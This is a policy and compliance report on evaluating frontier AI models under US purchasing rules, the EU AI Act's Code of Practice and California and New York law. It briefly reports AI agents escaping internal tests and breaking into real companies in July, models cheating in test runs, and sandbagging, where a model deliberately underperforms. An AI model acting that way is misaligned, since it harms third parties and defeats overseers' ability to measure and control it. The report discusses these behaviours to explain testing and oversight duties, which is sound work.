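The third row needs the most thought, because an institute's cyber tests don't cover political bias or truthfulness. The company can start with the duty to acknowledge uncertainty. It could take 20 new exercises, delete the login records that identify the intruder, and run the agent on each one. The correct answer is that the intruder's account can't be identified. If the agent names an account in six of the 20, the company has found a serious fault, since the agency might suspend an innocent employee. This would test the product better than questions about political history, although an agency could ask for both.

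The company also has to check that its evidence describes the product on sale. If CAISI tested a helpful-only model's ability to carry out attacks in June, the results don't establish how well the finished agent defends an office network in November. The company can accurately state that CAISI tested an earlier version and give the test's date and purpose. It needs CAISI's permission before sharing a confidential report.

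If the agent runs on another company's cloud service, that company may already have authorisation from FedRAMP, the federal programme that reviews cloud security. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that a vendor can use existing material like this to show that it has checked its subcontractors.

After the sale, the company must give 30 days' notice before replacing the model. It must report any material change that makes the model significantly less accurate, less safe or more biased within seven days, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It must also report any security incident that may affect government data within 72 hours.

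The company can use its 40 exercises to check whether an update has made the agent worse. Suppose the score falls from 40% to 35%, with five runs of each exercise before and after the update. On these fixed exercises, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 3.1 points. The five-point drop is therefore 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 20 runs of each exercise on both versions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 points, and the same drop would be just over three standard errors.

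Those 20 runs add up to 800 for each version, which would cost at most $1,600 at the company's limit of $2 a run. The company should do them before it releases the update, while it can still fix any problem, and keep the logs in case the agency later finds a drop in its own tests.

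## European and state law: where evaluation results become legal documents

A company that can't meet a purchasing rule may lose a government contract. If it breaks the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, the European Commission can fine it or restrict its model throughout the EU. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand developers' test results and to test models itself. The EU is therefore a better place to test the pre-compliance claim than Britain or Washington, where most of the schemes are voluntary.

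Under the Act, developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the duties into ten commitments.

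### Which models the European rules cover

The chapter applies to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common way to estimate the number is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the parameters are the model's weights. Suppose the company with the cyber-defence exercises trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. If the company then trains it on another 2 trillion tokens, the total rises to 1.02 × 10^25 and the presumption applies.

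A developer should make this estimate before it starts a large training run and notify the Commission if the result reaches the threshold, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the duties still apply if the Commission disagrees. A company whose model matches frontier models in cyber attack capability would find that hard to argue. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users.

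The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be covered. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it or consider capabilities as well. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

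### What the tests must include

A company that signs the Code has to assess four risks for every covered model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attack; and harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful people. It also has to look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights.

Signatories can't rely on fixed benchmarks alone and must include open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour that nobody predicted. Evaluations must also be rigorous. The Code's examples of rigour, which would be familiar to anyone who has worked with an institute, include using enough tasks to detect a real difference, keeping test questions out of the training data, repeating tests under different conditions and reading transcripts closely.

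Elicitation has to be at least as good as what the relevant attackers could achieve. If the company plans to publish the model's weights, its testers should therefore retrain the model. They also have to give the model tools like those its customers will use and guard against sandbagging, where a model does badly on purpose. If the company relies on safeguards to make a risk acceptable, it has to test those safeguards by attacking them.

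The testers need suitable qualifications. A relevant doctorate would do, as would three years' work in the field or having designed a widely used evaluation. They must also get:

- adequate access to the model, including a helpful-only version if one exists and, where appropriate, its internal workings;
- enough time, with at least 20 business days being appropriate for most tests;
- a computing budget that allows long runs and repeats;
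- engineers who can fix bugs and refusals that make the model look weaker than it is.

The Code's definition of a "model" generally includes versions with few or no safeguards, which matters for a company that sells only a restricted version in Europe. If Anthropic sold Fable 5.1 there, for example, its duties probably covered the full abilities of the underlying model, even though it offered Mythos 5.1 only to Americans.

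### When a company needs outside evaluators

Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions.

The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model. The new model must score no higher on short tests of general ability and of the dangerous skill, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no other reason to think it is riskier. A company can claim this exception for one risk and not another, so a model that is weak in biology but strong in cyber attack might need outside testers only for cyber.

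The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment, with a report to the Commission. The company must also know a lot about how the model works. Its own previous model may qualify, but Kimi K3 almost certainly doesn't, because it came out in 2026 and Moonshot hasn't signed the Code. The company's comparison with the strongest public model, which helped it choose its tests, would therefore not excuse it from outside evaluation.

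The second exception is for companies that search early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. The Code suggests a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If nobody suitable replies, the company may go ahead but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. One refusal from UK AISI probably wouldn't be enough to qualify for the exception. A company near the frontier should plan for that refusal, since the institute has tended to choose the strongest models. The call and the testing would together take eight weeks, not counting the time needed to fix any problems.

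An institute probably counts as an independent evaluator. The Code requires evaluators to be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer, to have relevant expertise and secure systems, and to agree to protect confidential information, but it doesn't exclude government bodies. The details were still unsettled in the summer of 2026, when the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified evaluators should be.

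After release, signatories give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. They generally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days, so the 90-day repair period the company might negotiate with an institute would be too long for these evaluators, unless earlier publication would materially increase the risk.

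### The report to the AI Office

Test results become a legal document in the Model Report. The company must give this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, by the time it puts the model on the market. The report includes:

- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and what could undermine that conclusion;
- all the evaluation results needed to understand the risks, with the methods, scoring and elicitation;
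- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the access and resources that internal and outside testers had;
- any reports from the outside evaluators, or the reason there were none;
- the safeguards and their limitations.

Because the samples are random, the company can't pick its most flattering transcripts. But if a model cheated in 20 of 200 runs, five random transcripts would include a run with cheating only about 41% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more transcripts, and the company should already have scanned all 200.

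The company can redact the AI Office's copy of the report only where national security law requires it. An American company that gets classified findings from a government test may have to leave them out, so it should ask the testers for an unclassified summary. If the report isn't ready at launch, the AI Office can accept it up to 15 business days late, provided the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim version.

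For its most capable models, the company usually has to update the report every six months. It must also finish a new assessment before releasing any deliberate change that undermines the old one, such as a new tool that makes the model better at hacking. It has to keep its evaluation records for at least ten years after launch, which is a good reason to store the test code and container images along with the logs.

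### Signatories and everyone else

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with systemic-risk models. xAI signed only that chapter, so it must use "alternative adequate means" to show that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright.

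Companies that sign nothing have to do the same for all their duties. Meta refused to sign and said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Euronews (2025). DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot aren't on the Commission's list either. If these companies' models are covered and on the European market, the companies still have to evaluate them. They can use different methods, but they have to convince the Commission that those methods satisfy the Act.

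Signing makes this easier but doesn't guarantee it. Samwald and colleagues write that following the Code isn't "conclusive evidence of compliance". A company that signs but runs poor tests could still break the law, and one with excellent tests could comply without signing.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models before their release and restrict access to them.

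The rules for these evaluations came into force on 10 August. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), officials can demand access to a model through an ordinary interface, and to its source code, its weights and the computers that run it. They can ask for everything the developer's own staff can see, and have the developer switch off logs of the officials' activity. The access has to be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so a question about refusals wouldn't normally justify a demand for the weights. But a company that has prepared only for the shallow access of the 2024 joint tests could have a lot of work to do at short notice.

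The Commission can appoint independent experts to test models on its behalf. When it judges their independence, it considers any contracts they have had with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. An evaluator that the developer hires before launch may therefore be a poor candidate to check the same model for the Commission later.

It is uncertain whether the Commission has enough people to use these powers. The Code's lead drafters had wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to have 100 staff. Just before enforcement began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

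The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests, one about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other sent to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

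In October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told European news agencies that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests (dpa, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents like those of July there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what OpenAI and Anthropic had changed (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that the two companies had briefed officials on the July incidents before making them public.

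The Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies for December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The legal question is difficult because the Act exempts some research and the break-ins happened during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk.

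The Commission has questioned both companies even though they had signed the Code and worked with institutes for years. Good test records should still help them answer.

### Turning an institute's file into a European one

Suppose the company's model was trained with more than 10^25 operations and the company wants to sell it in Europe. It already has a file from its work with UK AISI. The table shows how far that file would meet the Code's requirements.

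| The Code requires | Already in the file | Still to add |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate results | Standard errors, check for leaked questions, reviewed transcripts | Results under varied conditions |
| Results that apply outside the test | The ability tested and what the test leaves out | An account of how the simulated networks differ from real ones |
| Reproducible results | Inspect code, container images, full logs | A secure way to send them to the AI Office |
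| Elicitation that matches attackers' | Prompts, tools and several computing budgets | Retraining, if attackers could do it; checks for sandbagging |
| Tests of safeguards | Red-team findings, fixes and retests | Tests of any safeguards added since |
| Qualified testers with enough resources | Access agreement, hours and budget | Testers' qualifications; proof that 20 business days, or fewer, was enough |
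| Independent evaluation | The institute's report, if the company may share it | Reasons for choosing the institute; evaluators for other risks |
| Random samples | Transcripts | Five random ones from each evaluation |
| A decision that the risks are acceptable | A safety case for misuse | Risk levels fixed in advance, a safety margin and a named decision-maker |
| Incident reports | The plan for joint tests | The Code's deadlines |

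Most of the middle column is reusable. The Code supports the pre-compliance claim better than the American purchasing rules do, because it requires much the same tests, records and access that the institutes had asked for. OpenAI and Anthropic also began testing with institutes before the European duties applied. But the Code's drafters consulted developers and took account of international practice, so some of the similarity may come from the drafters copying what companies already did.

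The 40 cyber-defence exercises would contribute very little, because the Code is about whether the model could help carry out a break-in. The company would rely mainly on its attack tests, such as runs on a cyber range, and could use the defence exercises to describe what the product is for.

One institute's tests also won't cover every risk. Manipulation and loss of control aren't on the American centre's list, and UK AISI has dropped bias, which the Code says could contribute to systemic risk. Both institutes name chemical and biological weapons as priorities but don't mention radiological or nuclear ones. The company may need a university group to test for manipulation and a specialist to test for nuclear risks, or it may need to show that the "similarly safe" exception applies.

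A signatory has to conclude for itself that the risks are acceptable before it goes ahead, because no institute will make that decision for it. An institute can tell the company that its model completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts, but the company has to decide beforehand how many would be too many.

### California, New York and Illinois

American states set higher thresholds and leave more of the testing to developers. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also have annual revenue above $500 million.

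These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and use outside testers. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of the assessment and say how far outsiders took part. The law doesn't require them to hire an evaluator. Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to the Californian law, with similar thresholds and requirements.

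The table compares the state laws with the EU's rules. The last column assumes the company has used 1.02 × 10^25 operations and has annual revenue of €60 million.

| Law | Who is covered | What must be tested or audited | By whom | From when | Reaches the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates | Systemic risks and safeguards | The developer and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Yes |
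| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risks, with a published summary | The developer, which discloses outsiders' role | January 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, with similar thresholds | Catastrophic risks, under a published framework | The developer | January 2027 | No |
| California SB 813 | In the 2025 bill, developers that volunteer | In the 2025 bill, whether a developer meets safety standards | In the 2025 bill, private bodies the state approves | Unconfirmed | Perhaps, if it volunteers |
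| California AB 1405 | In the 2025 bill, AI auditors | In the 2025 bill, no new test; auditors enrol with the state | – | Unconfirmed | Perhaps, through an auditor it hires |
| Illinois SB 315 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The entries for SB 813 and AB 1405 follow the bills as lawmakers introduced them in 2025, and the final laws may differ. Before planning around either bill or the Illinois law, the company should check the enacted text for any revenue threshold and for what an audit has to examine. An auditor who checks that the company followed its own framework could work mostly from the evaluation file, but one who has to judge how dangerous the model is would need access to the model, as an institute does.

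Only the European threshold clearly applies to the company. To pass 10^26 operations, it would have to train its 100-billion-parameter model on about 167 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as it has used. If a large corporation bought the company, their combined revenue might pass $500 million, but SB 53 still wouldn't apply unless one of them had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

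The laws overlap enough that a larger developer can keep one file. METR (2025) has published a free example of a safety framework that draws on both the Code and SB 53. Developers can adapt its wording, though METR says the example isn't necessarily ideal.

The EU and California still define risk differently. SB 53 covers events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The causes it lists are help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyber attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control. Harmful manipulation is not on the list, so a manipulation test that a developer needs under EU rules could be unnecessary under SB 53.

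Deadlines for reporting incidents differ too:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| EU Code: serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code: a death | 10 days |
| New York: safety incident | 72 hours |
| California: critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

A developer covered by all three could write one factual account within 24 hours and adapt it for each authority. If one of the developer's test agents broke into a real company, as happened in July, every version of the account would require the transcript, the network settings and the time of discovery.

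### Do these duties burden smaller developers?

The cost of complying with the Code is a bigger problem for a small developer than for Meta, which complained that the Code restricts innovation but can afford a compliance department. Suppose each of the Code's four risks needs three testers for 20 business days, a total of 240 working days. That is about 2% of a year's work for a company with 50 employees, and 0.02% for one with 5,000. The maximum fine is also harsher on a small company. For a company with an annual turnover of €60 million, a €15 million fine would take a quarter of it, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

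Supporters of the rules can point out that very small developers rarely train models this large. A single chip running at 400 trillion operations a second would need about 7 million hours to reach 10^25 operations. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the final training run alone would cost about $14 million. A company that can raise this much can probably pay for a few months of testing. A model that can attack a hospital's network is also just as dangerous to the hospital if its developer has only 50 employees.

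Under the Code, small companies still have to run the tests, but they can put less detail in the Model Report and ask the AI Office for help with finding or supporting outside evaluators. Signatories of any size are excused from the Code's security measures for a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

That seems the right place to draw the line, as long as the threshold keeps up with the technology. If hundreds of unremarkable models pass 10^25, companies will spend money proving that they are harmless, and a small AI Office will have to read the reports. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants strong enforcement, thinks regulators should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models.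 Not all small businesses are asking for lighter regulation, either. When an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in July, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, criticised Europe's silence.

The AI Office also needs to check what developers tell it. In an open letter in November, civil society groups and researchers argued that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Uuk reports that the signatories expected European companies to benefit. A small developer with honest results has particular reason to want these checks, because a larger competitor could otherwise gain an advantage by testing less and claiming more. If the small developer has kept its tests in a form that UK AISI can run, the AI Office should be able to run them too.
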